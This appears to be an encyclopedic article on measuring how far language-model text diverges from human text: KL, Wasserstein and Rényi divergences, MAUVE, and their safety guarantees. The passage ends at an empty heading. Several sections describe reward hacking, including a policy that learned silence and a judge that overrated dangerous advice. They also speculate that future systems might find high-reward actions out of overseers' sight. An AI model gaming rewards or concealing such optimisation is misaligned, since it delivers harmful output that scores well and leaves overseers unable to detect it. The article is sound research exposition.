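# Semantic and embedding-based distances between model and human text

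## Comparing a model's writing with human writing

Semantic and embedding-based distances measure how much two bodies of text differ in meaning or in the behaviour they show. Researchers use them mainly to compare language models' output with human writing. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is more commonly used for this comparison, but it is based on the probabilities that models give to single words and parts of words, and does not account for whether two sentences mean the same thing. The comparison matters for AI safety because most language models first learn to imitate human text, and further training then moves them away from it.

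### Texts as draws from a distribution

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A sampling rule then uses these probabilities to choose the token. The simplest rule draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. Under any of these rules, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of choosing each successive token. The model and its sampling rule together therefore define a distribution over all possible texts, which *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) calls Q. Changing the sampling rule changes Q, even if the network stays the same.

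Human writing also forms a distribution, P. If a thousand people answer the same question, a few answers come up repeatedly, many come up once, and most possible answers never appear. Nobody has a formula for P, so researchers work from samples, which depend on who was writing and why. When there is a prompt, P and Q are distributions over replies to that prompt, and a comparison usually averages over many prompts.

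### Why closeness to people bears on safety

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system that imitates people well is unlikely to gain total control over humanity and then accept human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few who did would then accept extinction, so a system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Cohen and Hutter reply to six objections, most of which describe a subroutine inside the imitator that takes over its behaviour, and they find all six implausible. An earlier theorem formally supports the idea for an imitator that can consult its demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, there is an upper bound on its probability under the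 imitator.

This reasoning covers catastrophes that nobody has ever caused. It provides little reassurance about fraud or bad medical advice, because people produce both every day and a faithful imitator would produce them about as often.

A pure imitator also does no better than the people it copies, and developers want models that do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method, in which developers collect human preferences between replies, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score well. Researchers call the language model being trained a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply or action a probability. The reward is only a proxy for what people want, so a policy optimized hard enough for it produces bad replies that score well. Researchers track the policy's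 KL divergence from the starting model during training, and Lambert describes this as KL distance that the training method has "spent".

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers, an idea of Jessica Taylor's. A quantilizer ranks human demonstrations by the proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random among those. With q = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was among the demonstrators, so the average hidden harm can be at most ten times theirs. A smaller q increases the reward but loosens that bound. Carey tried the method on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. Agents that simply maximised the reward scored high on it but low on the true objective. Quantilizers beat these agents on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation on only one.

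### KL divergence, token by token

All of this needs a number for closeness. The usual one is

KL(Q || P) = Σ Q(x) · ln [ Q(x) / P(x) ],

where the sum runs over every possible text x. In words: draw a text from the model, work out how many times likelier the model was to write it than a person was, take the natural logarithm, and average over many draws. The unit is the nat. A text that the model is twice as likely to write contributes ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also changes when P and Q trade places, because KL(P || Q) averages over human texts instead of the model's, and for that reason it is not a distance in the strict sense.

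In practice the second distribution is rarely P. It is nearly always a reference model, the model as it stood before reward training, written here as Q₀. Both models build a reply one token at a time, so the probability of the reply is a product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The log ratio of a whole reply is therefore the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. An invented three-token reply shows the arithmetic:

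| Token | Probability under the policy | Probability under the reference model | Log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.69 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| doctor | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| Whole reply | 0.060 | 0.0375 | +0.47 |

Practitioners can't compute the full sum over all texts because there are infinitely many, so they sample replies from the policy and average their log ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is right on average but noisy. It can even be negative, which the true divergence never is, because a single reply can have a negative log ratio. At each position in a sampled reply, they instead compute the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, rather than using only the token that was sampled, and add these values up along the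 reply. The resulting estimate is still right on average, and its variance is never higher.

The calculation takes little compute because both networks supply the probabilities it needs. The policy generates a reply, and each model then runs over it once. The calculation can't be done with P in place of the reference model, because it fails at the first token: there is nowhere to look up the probability that a person would have opened with "See".

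The divergence in the other direction, KL(P || Q), is the average of ln P(x) over human texts minus the average of ln Q(x) over the same texts. Anyone with a sample of human writing and access to the model can estimate the second average, which is the quantity that ordinary training on human text increases. The first average is unknown, but it is the same for every model, so researchers can tell which of two models is closer to human text in this direction, but not how close either one is. Nucleus sampling prevents even this comparison, because a human text that contains a single discarded token has probability zero under Q, which makes the divergence infinite.

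### The reference model is a stand-in for people

A policy at zero KL from its reference model Q₀ is exactly as far from human writing as Q₀ is, so distance to Q₀ can stand in for distance to human writing only if Q₀ writes as people do. Lambert notes that the reference is most often an instruction-tuned model, which has already been trained to answer requests. Such models differ measurably from human writers. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models the first 500 words or so of thousands of human texts, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with what the human author had written next. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, …") at 5.3 times the human rate. The base versions of Llama 3, which had no instruction tuning, used most grammatical features at close to human rates, but the instruction-tuned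 versions did not.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy can match a reference model that imitates people very well and still have an infinite KL divergence from human behaviour. Suppose there is an action that people never take. The reference model has seen only a finite number of examples and cannot rule the action out, so it gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence between human behaviour P and the reference model Q₀ is still small, with KL(P || Q₀) at about 0.001 nats. If the policy Q is an exact copy of the reference, KL(Q || Q₀) is zero, but KL(Q || P) is infinite because the policy sometimes does what people never do. Training an imitator normally makes KL(P || Q₀) small, but a small divergence in that direction does not justify applying a human track record to the policy.

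### Writing what people would not, and leaving out what they would

Pillutla and colleagues distinguish two types of error, each measured by one direction of KL. In a Type I error, measured by KL(Q || P), the model writes things that people would hardly ever write, such as a paragraph that repeats itself endlessly. In a Type II error, measured by KL(P || Q), the model fails to write things that people do write.

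For safety, errors of commission generally matter more than errors of omission. People can act only on replies the model produces, and a model that never writes a limerick fails to cover human writing but harms nobody. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues favour KL divergence with the policy as the first argument for the same reason. This divergence is large when the policy makes a very bad outcome likely and the trusted distribution makes it unlikely.

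Omission becomes the more serious error when the missing text is a safeguard, such as a question back to the user. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a model to label each turn in two sets of chatbot logs and in a third dataset where a person played the assistant. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The tasks differed between the datasets, which weakens the comparison. Chatbots and human assistants both asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns.

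Such a gap might be harmful in medicine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested three models on four written cases. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the model's first reply gave advice on self-care or home management before the patient had answered any questions. Adding an instruction reduced this to zero. The test was small and had no clinicians for comparison, so it shows a hazard but not whether the models departed from human practice.

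KL(Q || P) suits errors of commission but is poor at detecting rare omissions. Suppose people ask a vital question in 2% of their replies and a model never asks it. The omission adds only ln(1/0.98), or about 0.02 nats, which would be hard to notice among ordinary differences in wording. The same omission makes KL(P || Q) infinite.

For some safeguards, human writing is no guide to what a model should write. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from the one 2022 model tested, and in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. Statements such as "I am an AI" counted as disclaimers, but advice to see a doctor did not. Human physicians do not write that they are AIs, so the later models had moved closer to human text in this respect, but had lost a protection.

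*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models repeat themselves and resemble one another when answering open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that the original work had no human baseline. It had measured the similarity between embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes from texts and that are meant to be close together when the texts are similar. The original threshold for convergence was a similarity of 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt passed this threshold even when the two answers expressed different ideas. They disputed only part of the finding. The original pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often, and 80.5% of the 750 metaphors for time in Schaeffer and colleagues'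 own sample compared it to a river.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) included a human baseline, but it came from only about three people. Repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Since a person can't be resampled, it is fairer to compare the human figure with the similarity between different models, which was 0.750. That is still higher, so model answers do seem less varied than human ones, though the size of the difference is uncertain. Similarity scores can't show whether this narrowing endangers anyone.

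### Which departures matter

Most of the distance between models and people is harmless. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used the word "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, which is a statistically large departure but not a dangerous one. A departure from human behaviour is safety-relevant if it makes harmful outputs or outcomes more likely. This includes leaving out a safeguard, giving a dangerous instruction, and causing harm that builds up over a long series of actions, each ordinary by itself. It excludes harm that a model does no more often than people do, which is left to other methods.

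Researchers have three main alternatives to comparing token probabilities. MAUVE sorts the embeddings of human and model texts into clusters and compares how much of each kind of text falls into each cluster. Wasserstein, Fréchet and kernel distances measure how far apart the two sets of embeddings are without clustering them. The third approach uses a classifier to label each text for a chosen behaviour, such as a false claim or dangerous advice, and compares the rates of that behaviour instead of the embeddings. The questions are whether any of these tracks safety-relevant differences between model and human text more reliably than token-probability divergence does, and how far researchers can trust the embeddings used in the first two.

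## What token-probability divergence guarantees and what it misses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether they can take two medicines together, and the combination is dangerous. For simplicity, assume only four replies are possible. The probabilities below are invented. P is the distribution of human replies, Q₁ is that of a model that words its refusals differently from people, and Q₂ is that of a model that gives the dangerous answer six times as often as people do.

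| Reply | P | Q₁ | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "No, don't take them together" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| B: "Don't combine them" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| C: "Ask a pharmacist" | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| D: "Yes, take them together" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Replies whose probability is the same under both distributions add nothing to KL, so each sum has only two terms:

KL(Q₁ || P) = 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.60) + 0.60 · ln(0.60/0.10) = 0.896 nats

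KL(Q₂ || P) = 0.55 · ln(0.55/0.60) + 0.06 · ln(0.06/0.01) = 0.060 nats

KL is fifteen times as large for the harmless rewording (Q₁) as for the extra dangerous advice (Q₂). A developer who capped KL at 0.1 nats would reject Q₁ and accept Q₂. B is six times as common in Q₁ as in human replies, and D is six times as common in Q₂, so the log ratio is ln 6 in both cases. But KL multiplies each log ratio by how often the model gives that reply, which is 60% for B and 6% for D, regardless of what the reply means.

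The same thing happens with single tokens. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical reference model that answers "cat" when asked what is in a picture of a small cat. One policy answers "kitten" and another answers "table". KL is infinite for both policies, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that is always finite, is the same for both.

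### Merging replies that mean the same

An obvious fix is to merge A and B into a single group, "no", before computing the divergence. People and Q₁ both give a reply from this group 70% of the time, and Q₂ does so 65% of the time. KL is now 0 for Q₁ and 0.059 nats for Q₂, so Q₁ ranks closer to people, as a safety researcher would want.

With real text, researchers usually use an embedding to group replies, and the grouping can be wrong. A and D share the words "take them together", so an embedding that gave too much weight to shared words might put D in the same group as the refusals. All three distributions would then have 71% of replies in that group and 29% in C. KL would be 0 for both models and would not reflect the extra dangerous advice.

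A short proof shows what grouping does to KL in general. Let g be the group that contains text x. The probability of x is the probability of its group times the probability of x within the group, so Q(x) = Q(g) · Q(x | g), and likewise for P. The log ratio then splits into two parts:

ln [Q(x)/P(x)] = ln [Q(g)/P(g)] + ln [Q(x | g)/P(x | g)].

Averaging both sides over the model's texts gives the chain rule:

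KL over texts = KL over groups + Σ Q(g) · KL within group g,

where the sum runs over all groups. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, derive this rule for the clusters that MAUVE uses. They put the human distribution first, but the algebra is the same in either direction.

The within-group term is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative, so grouping cannot raise KL. For Q₁, merging A and B removes all 0.896 nats, because all of the change was inside the group. For Q₂, it removes only 0.0003 nats. Adding D to the group removes all of the KL for Q₂ as well.

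By the data-processing inequality, if researchers put human and model texts through the same procedure, the KL divergence between the results cannot exceed the KL divergence between the texts. The procedure can be an embedding followed by clustering, a classifier's label, or even the verdict of an inconsistent human rater. The divergence between groups is therefore a lower bound on the divergence between texts. If the KL divergence over whole texts is exactly zero, the two distributions are identical, so no embedding or classifier can reveal a difference between them.

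Semantic measures have to be justified on other grounds. First, a good grouping discards harmless variation. The 0.06 nats from dangerous advice in Q₂ would be hard to pick out if the model had also changed its wording as much as Q₁ did, but after merging A and B, nearly all the remaining divergence comes from that advice. Second, grouping allows a model to be compared with actual people, because anyone with a sample of human writing can count the texts in each group. Pimentel and colleagues expect these counts to give estimates with less variance than modeling whole texts would, though the counts ignore all differences within a group.

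Amini and colleagues add up per-token KLs, which relies on the same rule, with texts grouped by their first token, then by their second, and so on. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the exact form, in which each per-token KL is an average over the beginnings that the policy generates.

### What a limit on KL guarantees

The chain rule with just two groups yields KL's most useful property for safety. Let E be any event, such as "the reply contains working instructions for a nerve agent", and sort all texts into those where E happens and those where it does not. If E has probability p among people and q under the model, then

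q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL(Q || P).

The guarantee holds for every event at once, including events nobody has thought of, and it doesn't require a classifier, an embedding or a list of harms. If people never do something, a policy with finite KL divergence from human behavior never does it either.

For events that are merely rare among people, the limit is much weaker than it may sound. The next table shows how far a policy can raise the probability of an event whose human probability is one in a million.

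| KL(Q || P), nats | Highest possible probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |

A divergence of 13.8 nats, which is ln(1,000,000), is enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain. The probability a policy can give the event rises so quickly with divergence because the event's rarity enters only through a logarithm. Making it happen 1% of the time takes about 0.08 nats, less than a tenth of the divergence Q₁ incurred by preferring one refusal to another. In the medicine example, a policy allowed the same 0.896 nats as Q₁ could have given the dangerous answer in 33% of its replies. A developer who wants the model to be free to reword its answers must therefore set a limit that also permits a good deal of harm.

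A KL limit gives even less protection against events that are common among people. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) considers a reference model that gives two options almost half of the probability each and a third option a tiny probability ε. Under a KL limit of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the policy can move probability almost freely between the two common options, but it can't raise the third enough to matter if ε is small enough. This requires an extremely small ε, since even at one in a billion the third option can still reach about 4%. If one of the common options is bad medical advice that half of all people would give, a model within that limit can give it nearly every time.

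Other probability-based measures can give weaker guarantees than KL. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Under a limit of 0.1, a policy can do something 10% of the time that people never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a policy maximizes a flawed reward under a total variation limit, the only actions it takes more often than the trusted policy are those that are best for the flawed reward. This holds even when the limit is measured against the trusted policy itself rather than an imitation of it. A limit on KL also limits total variation, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, but the converse does not hold.

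The event bound applies to the KL of a whole text or conversation, so a per-token average can make a large divergence look small. Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a chat and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. The Mixtral base model wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. They set a hard limit on the policy's KL from the reference of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode, which is under 0.1 nats per token. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty message from the student counted as neutral and earned a middling reward. Once both sides had fallen silent, the reference model also predicted more silence, so most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the reference model's transcripts to the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's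 in 84.7%.

A policy within 10 nats of a reference model can always do something that the reference model does only once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they infer that their policy was probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour, even though it was within 10 nats of the model trained to imitate humans. When they made the episodes longer and kept the 20-nat limit, silence became more frequent, although the KL per token fell. They also prove that, for an idealised imitator, collecting more human data would barely help. After an event that the data never contained, a policy can obtain nearly the highest possible reward at a KL that depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. As the data grow, the safe KL limit rises more slowly than any computable function that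 tends to infinity.

### What a small Wasserstein distance guarantees

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions of texts is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It depends on a chosen distance d(x, y) between individual texts, called the ground distance, which in practice usually comes from an embedding.

Suppose A and B are only 0.02 apart in the embedding, and A and D are 1 apart. Turning P into Q₁ means moving 0.50 of probability from A to B, so the distance from P to Q₁ is 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01. Turning P into Q₂ means moving 0.05 from A to D, so the distance from P to Q₂ is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The dangerous model, Q₂, is now five times as far from people as the harmless one, and nobody had to decide which replies belong in a group. But if A and D are only 0.1 apart in the embedding, the distance to Q₂ falls to 0.005, and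 Q₂ looks closer to people than Q₁ does.

The corresponding guarantee concerns average harm. Let h(x) be the harm done by text x, and suppose that harm varies smoothly with the embedding, meaning that there is a number L for which

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for every pair of texts.

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, with constant L. Moving a unit of probability from x to y changes the harm by at most L times the distance moved. Adding this up over the cheapest way of moving everything gives

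|average harm under Q − average harm under P| ≤ L · W(Q, P),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. No smaller multiple of W would do for every such function. As Na and colleagues note, one can also define the distance through functions with a constant of 1, and it then equals the largest gap in averages that any of them produces.

Let harm be 1 for D and 0 for the other replies, and let D be at distance 1 from each of them. Then L is 1. The bound for Q₂ is 0.05, which equals the rise in the probability of D, the dangerous answer. The bound for Q₁ is 0.01, although the true change is zero.

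The bad embedding puts D 0.1 from the nearest harmless reply, so harm rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, and L is 10. The bound for Q₂ is 10 × 0.005, which is again 0.05. The theorem is still correct, but a researcher must know L to use it, and finding L requires knowing how close the embedding puts harmful texts to harmless ones. Anyone who assumed that L was still 1 would conclude that average harm had risen by at most 0.005, a tenth of the actual increase. If the embedding gives A and D the same vector, no finite L exists, so the theorem gives no bound.

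This is a strong assumption for language, where a single "not" can reverse a piece of advice. Doses of 50 mg and 500 mg differ by one character, but the larger one may kill the patient. KL's guarantee needs no such assumption because KL never compares two texts with each other. For the same reason, KL cannot distinguish harmless rewording from a harmful change. A Wasserstein distance can, but only as well as its ground cost does, and even a good ground cost gives no general limit on how likely rare events are. For example, at a distance of 0.01, a policy can change half of its replies into texts 0.02 away, even if people never write those texts.

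### Rare errors in the reward

KL's event bound limits the probability of an event but not the size of its consequences. This is a problem when the policy optimizes a reward that is inaccurate on rare texts. The result is usually called reward hacking, in which the policy scores high on the trained reward while doing worse at what people wanted.

In reward training with a KL penalty, the ideal policy is found by multiplying each reply's reference probability by e^(β · reward) and rescaling the results to sum to one. A weaker penalty means a larger β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study a judge that errs only on rare outputs. Suppose the reference model is P from the medicine example, and let the dangerous answer D have a true reward of −1 and the other replies 0. The judge mistakenly gives D a score of +1. Because D makes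 up only one reply in a hundred, the judge's mean squared error on replies drawn from P is just 0.04, and it looks reliable. At β = 5, however, the ideal policy gives the dangerous answer 60% of the time, and its KL from the reference is 2.1 nats.

Checking more of the reference model's replies is an inefficient way to find such an error. When there are many different bad outputs, the number of labels needed grows in inverse proportion to how often the reference model produces them. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead ask experts to label texts drawn from a distribution that covers what an optimized policy might plausibly write. They tested this on clinical notes and a task about sycophancy, meaning answers that flatter the user. Correcting the judge with labels on the reference model's outputs left the reward hacking in place, but their method reduced it.

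*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under some conditions there need not be the warning that a KL of 2.1 nats might provide. It models the reward as the sum of true utility and an error that can make the reward heavy-tailed. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a familiar example. If the reward under the reference model is heavy-tailed and has a finite average, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL from the reference.

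One such policy raises the total probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for some fixed number c. These outcomes add at least c to the average reward, because each is worth more than t. If the reference model reaches them with probability r, the KL is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/r). With a heavy tail, ln(1/r) grows more slowly than t, so this bound shrinks towards zero as t increases. The table shows this for c = 10 and an invented reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t³.

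| Threshold t | Probability of a higher reward under the reference | Same, under the policy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a quintillion | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The average reward is about 15 higher than under the reference model in every row. If the tail probability had fallen exponentially, as e^(−t), the same construction would have needed nearly 10 nats each time.

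True utility hardly changes if it is light-tailed. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if a quantity's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its average can change by at most σ · √(2 · KL), which is 0.024σ in the last row. The policy has gained an enormous reward but is hardly more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

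The theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, so it applies to harm as well as reward. If the worst outputs can do vastly more damage than ordinary bad ones, a small KL divergence does not limit the average damage. It still limits how often the worst outputs occur, but even a rate of 0.001% would produce ten thousand of them in a billion replies.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely rise together under an ordinary KL penalty, but they expect trouble when developers hold KL at a fixed value, as some training methods do. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences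 that the larger reward model would overrate and found nothing extreme. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed. A reward model that takes texts of limited length also has a highest possible score, so its rewards can only resemble a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters.

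Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that utility can grow without limit when utility and error are light-tailed and independent of each other, but they concede that independence probably fails in real systems. They suspect that dependence between error and utility is why earlier experiments found that true quality falls under heavy optimization.

A companion post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, first stated that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference model by watching its behavior, because the two match almost all of the time. A commenter objected that the policy would have to encounter the extreme rewards during training, where they would be obvious outliers. This is a good objection for present methods, since developers can log every reward. The reply was that future systems might work out high-reward actions internally,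 without trying them where people could see. The post now uses "difficult" instead of "impossible".

Developers can avoid the problem by putting a ceiling on the reward, though this creates a new error if the stakes really are heavy-tailed. A trading system with clipped rewards has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. The alternative is to replace KL with a stricter divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, recommend the Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1:

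D_α(Q || Q₀) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ Q(x) · [Q(x)/Q₀(x)]^(α − 1).

Rényi divergence averages a power of the probability ratio where KL averages the logarithm, so a rare text that has become vastly more likely counts for much more. For the three policies in the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 to 13.8 to 18.4 nats while KL falls toward zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a family of heavy tails somewhat lighter than the one in the table. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, Rényi divergences of higher order held down extreme rewards better than KL did and kept the reward used in training closer to the true one.

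As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes KL. As α approaches infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio for any single text, which is the ratio that a quantilizer caps. This limit is the strictest member of the family, but it still measures only a ratio of probabilities. In the medicine example, it therefore gives the same value, ln 6, for the model that makes a safe refusal six times as likely and the model that makes a dangerous answer six times as likely.

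## MAUVE: comparing counts over clusters of similar texts

The medicine example had only four possible replies, so it was easy to see which ones meant the same thing. A real sample contains thousands of different texts, too many to sort by hand for every model. MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses embeddings to group similar texts automatically.

### From two samples to one score

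The calculation starts with a sample of human texts and a sample of model texts, 5,000 of each in the original experiments. GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, processes each text, and the vector it computes at the last token is the text's embedding. Pillutla and colleagues pooled the vectors from both samples and compressed them, keeping the directions that accounted for 90% of the variation. They then grouped the vectors with k-means, which places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The default is k = 500 clusters.

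The next step is to count the texts in each cluster. If 30 of the 5,000 human texts fall into a cluster, its probability under P is 0.006. Q is calculated the same way from the model's texts. P and Q are each a list of 500 proportions, and the remaining steps use only these lists.

The KL divergence between these lists would often be infinite, because some clusters contain texts from only one side. In a longer follow-up, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, found zeros in 2% to 8% of the counts for randomly sampled GPT-2 text, and in 29% to 37% for greedy text. The remedy is to compare each list with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. R is above zero wherever P or Q is, so KL(P || R) and KL(Q || R) are always finite. The first reflects the model's errors of omission and the second its errors of commission.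 Each value of λ then gives one point on a graph:

horizontal position = exp(−c · KL(P || R)), vertical position = exp(−c · KL(Q || R)), with c = 5.

The exponential turns a divergence of zero into 1 and a very large divergence into almost 0. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve from the upper left to the lower right. The MAUVE score is the area under this curve.

Suppose there are only two clusters, with P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1). The equal mixture is R = (0.7, 0.3), and

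KL(P || R) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.087 nats

KL(Q || R) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116 nats.

Multiplying by −5 and taking exponentials gives the point (0.647, 0.559). Two other mixtures show how the curve runs:

| λ | Mixture R | KL(P \|\| R) | KL(Q \|\| R) | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.223 | 0.037 | (0.328, 0.832) |
| 0.50 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.087 | 0.116 | (0.647, 0.559) |
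| 0.75 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.020 | 0.226 | (0.903, 0.323) |

The area under the curve is about 0.67. With c = 1 instead of 5 it would be about 0.98, so the size of the score depends on the choice of c. Pillutla and colleagues chose 5 because it spread their models' scores over a readable range, and they argue that c never changes which of two models scores higher. The ranking is certain to stay the same only when one model's curve lies above the other's everywhere. If the curves cross, a different c could reverse a close result.

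### What a score near 1 can hide

In theory, MAUVE equals 1 only if P and Q are the same distribution, but a computed score of 1 shows only that the cluster counts are equal. For a given set of clusters, a model that could produce only 500 texts, one from each cluster, would score 1 if it matched the proportion of human texts in each cluster. A model that matched human text except for replacing safe advice with dangerous advice from the same cluster would also score 1.

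The score is insensitive to rare events even when the clusters are perfect. If the clusters separated the replies in the medicine example exactly by meaning, the model that only reworded its refusals would score 1, as it should, but the model that gave the dangerous answer six times as often as people do would still score 0.99. In the 2021 tests, repeated runs of the same GPT-2 setting had a standard deviation of up to 0.018, which is larger than the gap between these two models.

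The mixing step is part of the cause. If a model does something in 1% of its texts that people never do, KL(Q || P) is infinite, but the MAUVE score is about 0.999. MAUVE therefore has no useful counterpart to KL's guarantee about events that people never cause. A researcher looking for hazards would learn more from the two lists of counts than from the score, by using them to find clusters where the model's share is many times the human share and reading the texts there.

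### The 2021 tests

For their main test, Pillutla and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first 35 tokens of each of 5,000 web articles and had it continue each one for up to 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words. They used the rest of each original article as the human text. Earlier research had found that greedy decoding produces repetitive text, that plain random sampling (ancestral sampling) does better, and that nucleus sampling usually does better still. The MAUVE scores for the largest GPT-2 model followed this order, at 0.016 for greedy decoding, 0.882 for ancestral sampling and 0.940 for nucleus sampling. Scores also rose with model size and fell as the texts got longer and drifted off topic.

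The usual measure at the time was generative perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is to another language model. Researchers wanted a model's text to match the perplexity of human text, which was 12.6 in this test. Greedy text had a perplexity of 1.3 and ancestral text 31.9, so the repetitive greedy text scored closer to human text. Pillutla and colleagues also built a generator to exploit this measure. It picked the first 15% of its tokens at random and chose the rest to bring the perplexity to the human level. It produced gibberish with nearly the same perplexity as human text and a MAUVE score of 0.057.

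Pillutla and colleagues then checked the scores against human judgement. Crowd workers compared pairs of continuations of at most 256 tokens. The continuations came from people and from eight GPT-2 settings (four model sizes, each with ancestral and nucleus sampling), which made 36 pairings with 90 ratings each. The researchers used these ratings to rank the eight settings, then correlated that ranking with the ranking by each automatic measure.

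| Question to the raters | Rank correlation with MAUVE | With generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more human-like? | 0.952 | 0.810 |
| Which is more interesting? | 0.810 | 0.643 |
| Which is more sensible? | 0.857 | 0.738 |

With eight settings, a correlation of 0.952 means that the MAUVE and human rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring pairs. In both pairs, nucleus text from a smaller model had the higher MAUVE score, but the raters found ancestral text from a larger model more human-like. The follow-up reports lower correlations of 0.857, 0.714 and 0.762 because it moves every score by one standard deviation in whichever direction lowers the agreement most. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, repeated this stricter calculation on new samples from the same eight settings and obtained the same three figures.

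This is good evidence that MAUVE could rank GPT-2's outputs by how natural they seemed in 2021. It is much weaker evidence about current models, whose text is far more fluent and differs from human writing in subtler ways than endless repetition. The raters also didn't judge whether a text was true or dangerous, so the correlations are not direct evidence about safety.

### Why it works

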